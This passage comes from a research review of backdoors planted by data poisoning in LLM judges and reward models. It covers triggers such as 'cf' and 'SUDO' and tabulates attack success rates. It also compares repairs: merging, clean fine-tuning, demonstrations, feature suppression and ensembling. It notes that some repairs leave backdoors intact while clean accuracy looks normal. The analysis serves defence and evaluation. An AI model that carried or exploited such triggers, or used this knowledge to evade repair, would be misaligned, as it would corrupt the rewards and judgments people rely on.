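One repair adds demonstrations to the prompt without changing the judge's weights. The prompt includes five worked examples of grading, with reasons, before the response to be graded. The examples are meant to make the judge imitate their reasoning instead of reacting to the trigger.

Tong and colleagues' clean fine-tuning relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old behaviour as they learn from new data. The paper does not report how many clean examples or training steps they used.

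For merging, they averaged the grading judge and the pairwise judge with equal weight, having poisoned both.

The table compares the grading judge's results with those of a judge trained on unpoisoned data. The mean grade is for triggered responses.

| Attacker's access | Judge | Attack success (%) | Mean grade | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Trained without poison | 0 | 1.31 | 42.5 |
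| Minimal | Poisoned | 1.25 | 2.33 | 55.0 |
| Minimal | After demonstrations | 12.5 | 3.24 | 41.2 |
| Minimal | After clean fine-tuning | 2.5 | 2.46 | 41.2 |
| Minimal | After merging | 1.25 | 2.38 | 35.0 |
| Partial | Trained without poison | 0 | 1.35 | 42.5 |
| Partial | Poisoned | 25.0 | 2.96 | 46.2 |
| Partial | After demonstrations | 0 | 1.59 | 50.0 |
| Partial | After clean fine-tuning | 0 | 1.49 | 36.2 |
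| Partial | After merging | 0 | 1.60 | 42.5 |
| Full | Trained without poison | 0 | 1.51 | 42.5 |
| Full | Poisoned | 93.8 | 4.90 | 45.0 |
| Full | After demonstrations | 75.0 | 4.65 | 25.0 |
| Full | After clean fine-tuning | 6.25 | 2.79 | 35.0 |
| Full | After merging | 0 | 1.62 | 53.8 |

Merging worked best against the full-access attack, lowering the mean grade to 1.62, close to the 1.51 of a judge trained without poisoned data. Demonstrations left most of the backdoor working and nearly halved clean accuracy. All three repairs succeeded against the weaker partial-access attack.

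Merging, clean fine-tuning and demonstrations did not help against the minimal-access attack. Poisoning had raised the mean grade of triggered responses by about one point. That mean stayed just as high after merging and clean fine-tuning, and rose further with demonstrations. The attack success rate does not reflect this because it counts only grades of 5, which the judge almost never gave. Merging also cut clean accuracy from 55% to 35%.

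The extra point may reflect general leniency rather than the trigger. If the trigger causes it, merging removed nearly all of a strong backdoor but none of a weak one. Simple dilution would instead shrink both backdoors by the same factor.

### What clean fine-tuning left behind

Under full access, the mean grade was 2.79 after clean fine-tuning and 1.62 after merging. The gap of 1.17 is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.28 even if the grades were spread as widely as a scale from 1 to 5 permits.

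General leniency is harder to rule out, but two comparisons with the partial-access judge make it less likely. Clean fine-tuning lowered that judge's mean grade to 1.49, so the procedure does not by itself make a judge lenient. The extra 5s in the poisoned data are also an unlikely cause. Tong and colleagues state that each grade makes up a fifth of the original data, so partial-access poisoning would raise the share of 5s from 20% to 28%, and full-access poisoning would raise it to 30%. Only the full-access judge stayed lenient after fine-tuning, although both judges were trained on almost the same share of 5s.

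The trigger therefore most likely still had an effect, although the evidence appears to come from one training run per condition. Deleting "cf" from the 80 responses would settle the question, since a fall from 2.79 to about 1.5 would confirm the effect.

Clean fine-tuning still removed far more of the backdoor than predicted by the toy reward model, in which clean comparisons leave the trigger bonus unchanged. One possible reason is that clean examples teach the judge to base its grade on the feedback it writes, which works against the backdoor even if the trigger never appears. The poisoned examples broke this connection, because Tong and colleagues changed the grade but kept the original criticism. In one of their samples, a response gets a 5 despite feedback that it lacks the depth needed for a 5. A scalar reward model writes no feedback, so clean data cannot weaken its backdoor in this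 way.

Judges may also change more than reward models during clean fine-tuning. A judge's training loss covers every word of its feedback, and no model can predict all of those words with certainty, so training keeps changing the judge's parameters. A reward model's gradient shrinks once it ranks a pair confidently. If these explanations are right, clean fine-tuning would remove less of a backdoor from a reward model than it did from this judge. Tong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

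### The pairwise judge

For the pairwise judge, the appendix reports results only for demonstrations and merging, not for clean fine-tuning. Each cell below gives attack success in percent, followed by clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attacker's access | Trained without poison | Poisoned | After demonstrations | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18.8 (78.8) | 31.2 (65.0) | 32.5 (82.5) | 46.2 (68.8) |
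| Partial | 27.5 (78.8) | 25.0 (43.8) | 27.5 (73.8) | 12.5 (68.8) |
| Full | 22.5 (78.8) | 95.0 (53.8) | 93.8 (85.0) | 58.8 (56.2) |

Under full access, poisoning raised attack success from 22.5% to 95.0%, and merging lowered it to 58.8%, undoing half of the increase. The 95% confidence interval for the merged judge's rate runs from about 48% to 69%, clearly above the 22.5% for a judge trained without poison.

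Under minimal access, attack success rose from 31.2% to 46.2% after merging. That is 12 more prompts out of 80, and a change of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in 20. This is weak evidence that merging made the backdoor worse, and there is no sign that it helped. The partial-access results are little use for judging removal, because the attack had failed before any repair began, with the poisoned judge choosing the attacker's answers no more often than the unpoisoned one did.

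Demonstrations raised the full-access judge's clean accuracy from 53.8%, barely above guessing, to 85.0%, but attack success stayed at 93.8%. A developer who looked only at trigger-free inputs would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. The higher clean accuracy also makes it unlikely that the judge simply favoured the attacker's model on all inputs. A judge trained without poison rarely prefers the attacker's answers, so a judge that always preferred them could hardly agree with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of trigger-free pairs.

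Merging presumably produced one model for each level of access, which the researchers tested in both formats. If so, the same weights gave 0% attack success in grading and 58.8% in comparison. Part of the gap could come from how each test defines success, since a small remaining bonus might decide a close comparison without raising a poor response's grade to 5. But the mean grade, which would reflect a smaller increase, had also returned almost to normal. The paper does not explain the difference.

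A reward model's ranking also depends on the difference between two responses, so the pairwise result is probably the better guide to how merging would affect it. The analogy is imperfect because a pairwise judge reads both responses together, while a scalar reward model scores them separately. The evidence is also narrow, since the 58.8% comes from one trigger and one strongly backdoored judge. The other two triggers failed on the pairwise judge even under full access, with attack success of 10.0% for biblical style and 6.25% for sentence structure.

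### Dilution with two poisoned judges

Tong and colleagues argue in their paper that merging works by dilution, with the backdoor weakening when the poisoned model has a small enough weight in the average. On their conference poster, they add that training is partly random, so the backdoor sits in different parameters in each model and averaging weakens it.

The argument about weight applies to merging one poisoned model with one clean model, but here both judges were poisoned. If both had the same trigger effect b, the merged judge would also have effect b under the first-order approximation, wherever each backdoor was located.

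The location of a backdoor in a network with several layers can affect how much of it survives averaging because, as in the two-layer example, detection strength and weight multiply. Suppose the trigger can influence the verdict by two routes, and each of two judges uses only one route, with an effect of 2 × 2 = 4. If the judges use different routes, each route in the averaged model has an effect of 1 × 1 = 1, so the total is 2, half of the original. If both judges use the same route, the averaged model keeps the full effect of 4.

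The poster's explanation is therefore possible, but it depends on a separation that Tong and colleagues do not report measuring. Some overlap is likely because both judges started from the same Mistral weights.

Another possibility is that the two judges learned different backdoors. The grading judge learned to write "5" when the input contained "cf", and the pairwise judge learned to name the response that contained "cf". When the merged model grades a single response, the pairwise judge's weights may act much like those of a clean model, because that judge never learned to answer with a number. This would explain the result for grading, but by the same reasoning, merging should also have worked for comparisons, where it removed only half of the effect.

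*BadJudge* does not test the case where a developer averages several reward models that carry the same backdoor because they were trained on the same poisoned comparisons. Merging two grading judges trained on the same poisoned data would test that case. Merging a poisoned grading judge with a clean pairwise judge would show how much the second backdoor matters, and merging two clean judges would show how merging itself changes the grades. The paper reports none of these controls. It cites *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) as support for merging, but that study found that attack success in text classification fell by an average of 75%, well short of complete removal.

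### Small samples and single runs

The test used 80 prompts, so each answer changes the measured rate by 1.25 percentage points. The reported 0% is compatible with the merged grading judge still giving a 5 to as many as about 3.7% of triggered responses. At that true rate, the chance of seeing no 5s in 80 responses would be (1 − 0.037)^80, or about 5%.

The sample is also too small to rank merging above clean fine-tuning by attack success alone. The attack succeeded on 0 of 80 responses after merging and 5 of 80 after clean fine-tuning, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the true rates were equal. The mean grades distinguish the two repairs much more clearly. Under full access, clean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 53.8% after merging, a difference of seven prompts, and fell to 35.0% after clean fine-tuning. Both changes are well within sampling error.

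These calculations cover only the choice of prompts. Training the same judge again could also change the result, and the paper is unclear about how often Tong and colleagues did so. They state that their main attack results are averages over three random seeds. With 80 prompts, a percentage from a single run must be a multiple of 1.25. An average of three runs moves in steps of about 0.42 points, so only about one in three averages should be a multiple of 1.25. Yet all 36 percentages for poisoned judges in the main results are multiples of 1.25, allowing for rounding. That would be extremely unlikely for averages, and the training settings list only one seed, 42, so the percentages look like results from single runs. The percentages for the repairs follow the same pattern, though Tong and colleagues do not claim to have averaged those.

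Attack success seems to vary widely between runs. Partial-access poisoning added "cf" to about 10,000 examples and changed the grades of roughly 8,000, and attack success reached 25%. In a separate experiment with full access and a 1% poisoning rate, only about 1,000 examples had changed grades, yet attack success was 76% according to the appendix and 81% according to the main text. The partial-access attack should have been at least comparable, since it taught the same link with about eight times as many changed grades. For the biblical style, attack success was higher under partial access (85.0%) than under full access (62.5%). Tong and colleagues conclude that attacks grow stronger with the attacker's access, but luck in training or an unreported difference in procedure could account for much of the pattern. Each repair was also run only once, so it remains unclear which is best.

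### Later work on judges

No replication of these repair experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works for *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and reviewed 45 in detail. *BadJudge* is the only one they list that plants a backdoor in a judge. They left out most preprints, so they could have missed a recent test.

Studies of backdoor repair from 2026 focus mainly on models that write answers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tries to remove triggered rudeness and unjustified refusals, and uses a judge only to measure the results. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) deals with triggered sentiment, refusals and malicious code insertion.

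*ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some are similar to backdoored judges in that they misclassify the safety of text when the input contains a trigger. The benchmark scores defences on whether they recover the trigger and does not measure whether they remove the backdoor. A developer could still use a recovered trigger to try to remove the backdoor, by adding it to correctly labelled training examples.

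*BadJudge* also reports no attempt to repair the models in several of its attacks. Tong and colleagues backdoored a safety filter, which raised the share of toxic prompts it passed as safe from 45% to 83%. They also backdoored a model that ranks search results, which then put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of queries. In another experiment, the trigger made a judge give a competitor's responses the lowest grade, with a 96.2% success rate when the attacker had full access. The paper's evidence on removal therefore covers only triggers that make a judge favour a response.

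Output ensembles of backdoored judges also remain untested. The nearest evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the judge in the text it evaluates. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which such attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against single judges, while committees of seven different models reduced the rate to as low as 10–19%. A committee with one poisoned member should resist a backdoor better than it resists prompt injection, because a planted trigger works only on models that have learned it, while an injected instruction can fool several clean models at once.

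## Experiments on backdoored scalar reward models

Only one published study appears to have repaired a backdoored scalar reward model. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, researchers at ETH Zurich worked on the released 7B model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned at a 10% rate with the trigger "SUDO". They left the model's weights unchanged and intervened in its calculations each time it scored a response, so they did not test retraining, weight averaging, ensembling or distillation. The better of their two methods corrected about 95% of the verdicts that the trigger had reversed, but it relied on examples that contained the trigger.

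### How far the trigger reaches

The researchers tested the model on 2,312 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness test data. Without the trigger, the model ranked 73.9% of them correctly. Inserting "SUDO" just before the assistant's reply reversed 92.5% of these correct rankings (1,580 pairs).

If the trigger changed only correct verdicts, accuracy on triggered pairs would be about 5.5%. Rando and Tramèr measured 27.2% on a similar test set, so the trigger must also correct roughly four in five of the verdicts the model otherwise gets wrong. A perfect repair would undo these corrections too, bringing accuracy on triggered pairs to about 74%.

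The researchers repeated the test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. The better response was the dataset's best answer, and the worse one was a Llama model's answer that differed too much from the reference answers. "SUDO" flipped 96.9% of the correct verdicts (665 pairs). The poisoned training comparisons were all about harmlessness, so the model seems to have learned to reverse its verdicts in general, not just to prefer harmful responses.

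### Finding the trigger inside the model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Each layer of the 7B model outputs 4,096 numbers at each position in the text. A concept usually involves many of these numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts, so it is hard to pick out the ones that respond to the trigger.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. Its encoder turns the 4,096 numbers into 16,384 others, called features, most of which are zero for any one piece of text. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each feature's value by a fixed direction for that feature and adding the results. Training penalises reconstruction errors, and it also penalises large feature values, which keeps most features at zero. Many of the features correspond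 to something recognisable. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model and found a feature for content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes.

The ETH Zurich researchers trained their sparse autoencoder on layer 12, a middle layer, using about 16 million tokens from Anthropic's data. They first tested whether the features reveal the trigger. They averaged the features over each response, took the absolute difference between the two averages in each pair, and trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered pairs from clean ones. On the harmlessness data, the classifier was 92.7% accurate, compared with 54.3% for the same classifier on raw activations. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 99.3% and 88.7%.

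The gap on the harmlessness data may be exaggerated. Another classifier used the principal components of the raw activations, a compressed version of them, and was right only 34.5% of the time, well below chance. Each comparison presumably entered the data twice, with and without the trigger, so a random split would often put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. A classifier that memorised comparisons would then mislabel the second copy. If this happened, it put the raw activations at a disadvantage, and keeping both copies on the same side of the split would give a fairer comparison.

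### Suppressing the features that the trigger activates

The first repair method removes the trigger's features from the activations:

1. Run the model on comparisons with and without the trigger, and record the features for every response.
2. For each feature, subtract its average value without the trigger from its average value with it.
3. Select the 200 features with the largest increase, about 1.2% of the total.
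4. Whenever the model scores a response, multiply these 200 features by a factor near zero, rebuild the activations from the result, and pass them to the next layer.

The researchers tried factors from −0.001 to −1 and chose −0.001 as their representative setting. With that factor, a feature with a value of 3 contributes −0.003 times its direction instead of 3 times, so the method effectively deletes it. It does this on every input, because it doesn't check for the trigger.

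### Learning a correction to the reward

The second method leaves the activations alone and adds a number to the final score:

corrected reward = r(x, y) + c(x, y)

The correction c is a weighted sum of the features, after a step that puts them on a common scale. Training sets the 16,384 weights and one constant using two losses. For a triggered pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 − corrected margin)

For a clean pair, the loss is 0.05 times the sum of the two squared corrections. Suppose the trigger turns a margin of 2 into −2. The correction must add 3 to the margin to bring the first loss to zero, for instance by adding 1.5 to the better response's score and subtracting 1.5 from the worse one's. The same correction on a clean pair would give a loss of 0.05 × (1.5² + 1.5²), or about 0.23. Training therefore favours features that are active only when the trigger is present.

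As a baseline, the researchers also tried steering on raw activations. This method calculates the average change that the trigger causes in the activations and subtracts a multiple of that change from every input's activations.

### What the repairs restored

The researchers calibrated each method on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, about 474 flipped pairs for harmlessness and 200 for TruthfulQA. They had selected pairs that the model ranks correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, so the unrepaired model scores 100% on the clean versions and 0% on the triggered ones. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly after each repair.

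| Method | Harmlessness, triggered | Harmlessness, clean | TruthfulQA, triggered | TruthfulQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on raw activations | 0.8 | 98.1 | 2.0 | 90.0 |
| Suppressing 200 random features | 14.1 | 95.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Suppressing the trigger's features | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Learned correction from raw activations | 14.0 | 96.6 | not reported | not reported |
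| Learned correction from principal components | 18.2 | 96.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Learned correction from sparse features | 21.3 | 97.7 | 91.5 | 99.5 |

Deleting random features is the most informative control. It lost as many clean verdicts as deleting the trigger's features but restored only 14.1% of the flipped ones. The reversal therefore depends on a small, identifiable set of features. The loss of clean verdicts probably comes from rebuilding the activations imperfectly, or from deleting 200 features, whichever they are.

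The researchers observed that many features rarely active on clean text become strongly active on altered text. If the features behind the "SUDO" reversal behave this way, fine-tuning on clean comparisons would provide little training signal for the weights that use them, as the toy reward model predicts. This is an inference, since the study did not fine-tune the model.

The learned correction did far worse on harmlessness than on TruthfulQA, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that the two responses in each TruthfulQA pair come from different sources, so the correction could learn to recognise the style of the dataset's reference answers without undoing the reversal. This shortcut is not available in Anthropic's harmlessness data, where language models wrote both responses. On harmlessness, sparse features beat principal components by only 3.1 percentage points, which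 could be chance.

The researchers also calibrated the methods on a mixture of "SUDO" pairs, paraphrased responses, and responses with added praise or warnings. Suppression then restored 78.0% of the flipped harmlessness pairs. Suppression calibrated separately for each type would restore about 75% of the same mixture, so combining the types did no harm, though the calibration data still contained "SUDO".

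Suppression barely affected the poisoned model's other abilities. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 41.8% to 41.3%. This is limited reassurance because the model was already weak. On a much stronger reward model with 4 billion parameters and no known backdoor, suppressing the features linked to paraphrases or added phrases lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 83.0% to below 60%. Suppressing a backdoor in a good reward model might therefore reduce its accuracy more than it did here.

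### The defender must already know the trigger

Both methods need paired examples with and without the trigger. The paper describes its calibration sets as perturbations "that developers can simulate themselves". Developers can write paraphrases and added phrases, but a developer who downloads a poisoned model does not know which trigger word to insert.

A developer who knows the trigger has simpler options. Deleting "SUDO" from the prompt would correct the rankings of all the flipped pairs in this test, because the model ranked every one correctly without it. Judging by the toy model, further training on correctly labelled comparisons that contain the trigger should also work and, unlike deletion, would change the weights.

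The methods would be much more useful if they worked on triggers absent from the calibration data. The researchers tested transfer only for perturbations other than triggers, on a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B. With new wordings for the added praise and warnings, the learned correction restored 68.7% of flipped pairs, compared with 81.3% for familiar wordings. With paraphrases by a different language model, it restored 17.8%, compared with 20.5%. These results may not carry over to triggers, because two arbitrary trigger words may have nothing in common, while new praise is similar in meaning to old praise. The two words might still activate the same features for reversing a verdict. Transfer could be tested directly by poisoning a model with two triggers, calibrating on one and measuring the correction on the other.

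Even when suppression works, the backdoor remains in the weights, so running the model without the suppression step brings back the full reversal. Later fine-tuning or weight averaging would also change the activations, so the developer might have to retrain the sparse autoencoder and select new features.

The published percentages also measure only how the responses are ranked. The paper's plots show that both methods raise the margins of triggered pairs, but the paper gives no number for how much of the trigger effect remains. The researchers suggest monitoring these features during reinforcement learning, but have not yet trained a language model against the repaired reward model.

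### Word and sentence triggers in the response

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* covers triggers in responses but reports no attempt to remove them. The researchers tested "GOOD!" and the whole sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" as triggers, with the same placement and 1% poisoning rate for each. The four datasets covered question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

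The table gives averages over the four datasets, in percent. They are recalculated from the individual results because two of the printed averages do not match those results.

| Trigger | Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | GPT-2, 0.1B | 86.2 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Word | LLaMA, 7B | 85.5 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Sentence | GPT-2, 0.1B | 89.2 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
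| Sentence | LLaMA, 7B | 88.4 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

The sentence trigger worked slightly better than the word trigger, and the larger model was almost as vulnerable as the smaller one. The clean accuracy of 75.2% is doubtful because it includes a result of 88.7% on the paraphrasing data, which is five points higher than the unpoisoned model's and may be a misprint. On the other three datasets, poisoning with the sentence trigger lowered the LLaMA model's clean accuracy by nearly two points.

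Rando and Tramèr's 7B model, also poisoned at a 1% rate, ranked the worse response first in about 58% of triggered pairs. Reward models may therefore learn to give a bonus to responses that contain a trigger more easily than they learn to reverse their rankings when a trigger is present, although the two studies used different data and base models. The paper also does not report how often these phrases of praise mislead an unpoisoned model.

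The same paper proposes two methods to make reward models more consistent, meaning better at telling which response fits which prompt. ConvexDA replaces words in the training responses with synonyms and trains on one altered version of each example. RewardFusion finds training examples that closely resemble the response being scored and averages their rewards with that response's own reward, giving more weight to closer matches. The researchers did not test either method against their backdoors.

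RewardFusion could dilute a trigger's effect much like an ensemble. Suppose a trigger adds 4 to a response's reward, and the method finds one training example without the trigger that has a similarity of 0.96. The response's own reward has a weight of 1/1.96, so about 2 of the 4 would remain. But the method accepts only examples with a similarity above 0.95, and a new response may have none, in which case the full bonus remains. The method could also match the response to poisoned training examples, whose rewards are inflated too. ConvexDA might replace "GOOD!" with synonyms in some poisoned examples, but the model could then learn to reward those synonyms as well.

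### The missing direct tests

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that plants a trigger in a scalar reward model for text and then tests whether the trigger survives clean fine-tuning, weight averaging, output ensembling or distillation. The closest work intervenes earlier, in the training data.

*RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack that swaps the labels of chosen comparisons so that the language model learns to write longer responses. In one version, the model does this only when a trigger word is present. As a defence, the researchers removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss and trained again. This reduced the excess length but made the language model's responses more harmful. The result concerns a reward model trained on filtered data, so it does not show whether a backdoor survives in weights that already contain it.

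Shi and colleagues use a more targeted filter, which scores how much safer the preferred response is than the rejected one, based on sparse features. They discard the lowest-scoring comparisons and train a new reward model, which did better on safety tests. The "SUDO" comparisons label a harmful response as preferred, so such a filter might catch many of them. But a developer who has only the finished model, and not the poisoned data, couldn't use it.

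Filtering also matters for clean fine-tuning, which requires clean comparisons. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) presents an attack on reward models for image generation in which the poisoned image pairs look harmless to a human. If a similar attack worked on text, a developer might mistake poisoned comparisons for clean ones and reinforce the backdoor while trying to remove it.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

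The released "SUDO" model is a convenient starting point, but a single model can't show how much results vary between training runs. A better experiment would use 16 reward models, all starting from the same pre-trained weights so that averaging is feasible. Twelve would be backdoored, with three training runs for each combination of trigger ("SUDO" in the prompt or "GOOD!" in the response) and poisoning rate (1% or 10%). The other four would be trained on unpoisoned data.

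For the prompt trigger, the most useful measure is the slope of a line fitted to each pair's margin with the trigger, plotted against its margin without it. The slope is 1 for a model that ignores the trigger and −1 for a model that reverses every margin. Unlike attack success, the slope changes even when no verdict flips. It also stays the same if an operation shrinks all rewards by the same factor. For the response trigger, the equivalent measure is the average bonus divided by the typical size of a clean margin.

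The table shows the main tests and what the simplified models predict for a prompt trigger that fully reverses the margins. The predictions assume that the poisoned and clean models give rewards on the same scale.

| Operation | Test | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Several learning rates and amounts of clean data | Near −1 at low learning rates |
| Output ensemble (mean) | One poisoned model and one clean model | 0 |
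| Output ensemble (mean) | One poisoned model and four clean ones | 0.6 |
| Weight averaging | One poisoned model and one clean model | 0 to 0.5 |
| Weight averaging | One poisoned model and four clean ones | 0.6 to 0.92 |
| Averaging or ensembling | Three models poisoned with the same data | Near −1 |
| Distillation | New student, no trigger in the transfer data | Near 1 |

For weight averaging, the lower figure is the first-order prediction, and the higher one applies if the trigger effect is a product of two parts that both shrink. Testing averages and ensembles would take the least compute because both can reuse the 16 models without further training. These tests would also show whether the median or the minimum protects better than the mean.

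Clean fine-tuning needs more care, as *When the World Lies* (2026) shows for backdoored world models. A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent practises a task, so its faults can affect the agent much as a reward model's faults affect a language model. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned world model and a never-poisoned one on the same clean data, then trained a new agent in each.

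After retraining on all the clean data at a learning rate of 0.0001, the agent from the poisoned model scored 952 without the trigger and only 17 with it. At a learning rate of 0.003, the trigger no longer lowered the score, which was 648 without it and 670 with it. But the higher rate also damaged the model that was never poisoned, whose agent's score without the trigger fell from 957 to 156. The poisoned model's agent oddly scored much higher than the clean model's at this rate, which suggests that results there vary widely and need repeated runs.

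A reward-model experiment should include the same control. It should also retrain the model on comparisons it has not seen, because the model already ranks many of its training pairs confidently and would learn little from them. Another group of models should train on correctly labelled comparisons that contain the trigger. If this did not remove the backdoor, the fine-tuning would be too weak, and the results with clean data would be little evidence that the backdoor survives clean retraining.

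The main variables in distillation are the student's starting weights, which could come from the original pre-trained model or the poisoned teacher, and the share of transfer texts that contain the trigger, which could be 0%, 0.1% or 1%. Training some students on scores and others on labels would show whether the size of the teacher's errors matters.

About 2,200 test pairs would be enough for each model. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be roughly one percentage point, compared with five to six points for the 80 prompts in the judge experiments. Variation between training runs would then be the main source of uncertainty, so each condition needs several runs.

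Two further tests would show whether a low trigger effect is enough in practice. The first is to train repaired and never-poisoned models on about 50 poisoned comparisons. If the repaired models learned the backdoor faster than the never-poisoned ones, some of it must have survived the repair. The second is to train language models against some of the repaired reward models. A partial repair might still protect the language model, because Rando and Tramèr's backdoor did not carry over from the reward model at low poisoning rates.

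## Averaged and ensembled reward models trained on mislabelled comparisons

Several research groups have swapped the labels of randomly chosen comparisons, usually a quarter of them, to imitate annotators who disagree or make mistakes. They then trained reward models on this data and averaged the models' weights or combined their scores. These experiments contain no trigger, and how far their results apply to backdoored models depends on where the backdoor comes from. A developer might combine one backdoored model, such as a downloaded one, with several clean models, or might unknowingly train every model on the same poisoned comparisons.

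### Averaging the weights

Ramé and colleagues introduced weight averaging for reward models in *WARM* (January 2024). They start with a language model trained to write summaries, attach a new final layer and train that layer first. They then fine-tune several copies of the whole model on the same comparisons and average the resulting weights. The copies get the comparisons in different orders and use slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). In one variant, the copies also start from different checkpoints of the summary training.

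The averaged models have to differ, because averaging identical models achieves nothing. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single training run, which takes less compute, but accuracy improved less because the early checkpoints were too weak and the late ones were too similar.

The test with wrong labels used a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, with 25% of the training labels swapped. Pairs of reward models were trained on this dataset, and averaging the two models' weights was compared with averaging their scores. The paper shows the results only in plots, so the accuracies below are approximate.

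| Comparisons | Accuracy (%) | Weight averaging compared with score averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Training, swapped labels | 45–49 | Much lower |
| Training, correct labels | 89–90 | Slightly lower |
| Held out, same source | 77–78 | Equal or slightly higher |
| Held out, summaries by other models | 71–72 | Higher |

In the first row, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. A model that had memorised none of the swapped labels would agree with about 23% of them, since it misjudges held-out comparisons at roughly that rate. These models agreed with nearly half, and weight averaging lowered the figure by only a few percentage points, so most of the memorised errors remained in the averaged model.

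Averaging more models should remove more of them. Ramé and colleagues' p² rule, where p is the chance that a run learns a feature, assumes a very large number of runs. With M runs, an ensemble still gives the feature a weight of p, and weight averaging gives it

expected weight = p² + p(1 − p)/M

| Chance that a run learns the feature | Ensemble of any size | Average of 2 models | Average of 6 models | Average of very many |
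|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper rows apply to wrong labels that only some runs memorise, and the last row applies to a trigger that every run learns. Averaging has no effect on such a trigger, however many models the developer trains. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge a milder case of this problem, writing that if every reward model relies mainly on summary length, the averaged model will probably do so too.

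They also used the averaged models to select summaries and to train language models. A larger reward model scored the results higher than those from an ensemble, both with and without swapped labels. The ensembles had only two members, to save computing time, while some averages combined six or ten models. Weight averaging also scored higher when both methods used two models, which is the fair comparison. The paper's headline result, a 79.4% win rate over a language model trained with a single reward model, comes from the experiment with correct labels.

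### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, kept the models separate. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human annotators, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

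Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the five scores. The first two are the mean and the minimum, and the third penalises disagreement:

combined reward = mean − λ × variance

With λ at 0.5, a response on which the five members disagree needs a higher mean to win.

They tested these rules by choosing the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and rating the choice with the gold model. All three rules improved the gold rating over a single reward model, by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with 25% wrong labels. But with wrong labels the mean still overoptimised, meaning that beyond a certain point, choosing from more responses lowered the gold rating. The minimum and the variance penalty avoided this.

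In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance among its scores reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

Taking the minimum score works only if at least one member does not overrate a bad response. The good results therefore suggest that the members' errors differed, even though all five trained on the same wrong labels.

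### Errors that members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about ensembles, using human labels without adding artificial errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them distinguish errors introduced in pretraining from those introduced in fine-tuning.

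The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretrained bases scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Models that shared a base tended to score the same responses too highly.

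Ensembles with a shared base therefore helped less than ensembles with different bases. Eisenstein and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter models to select summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an unselected one. The win rate was 85.3% for an average single model, 87.3% for five models with the same base and 90% for five models with different bases, so sharing a base lost more than half of the gain over a single model. The choice of rule for combining the models' scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

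Unlike ensembling, weight averaging works only for models that share a pretrained base. If an attacker had tampered with that base, every model fine-tuned from it could inherit the backdoor, and only an ensemble of models with different bases would be likely to include clean ones.

Reward models with different bases still shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the ensembles and found five habits that the ensembles did not prevent. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50% for both the ensemble and three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

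The preference for lists is surprising because they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, yet every member learned to reward length. If separately trained models all learn such faint patterns, they should easily learn the same trigger when it predicts the label in every comparison where it appears.

Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles nearly eliminate overoptimisation. However, they used a gold model to label comparisons, which may have made the problem easier than human labels would. The errors they added were also random, and random errors differ most between runs.

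### How random swaps weaken a single model

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) shows why random errors are hard to notice. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's comparison data, then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the resulting data.
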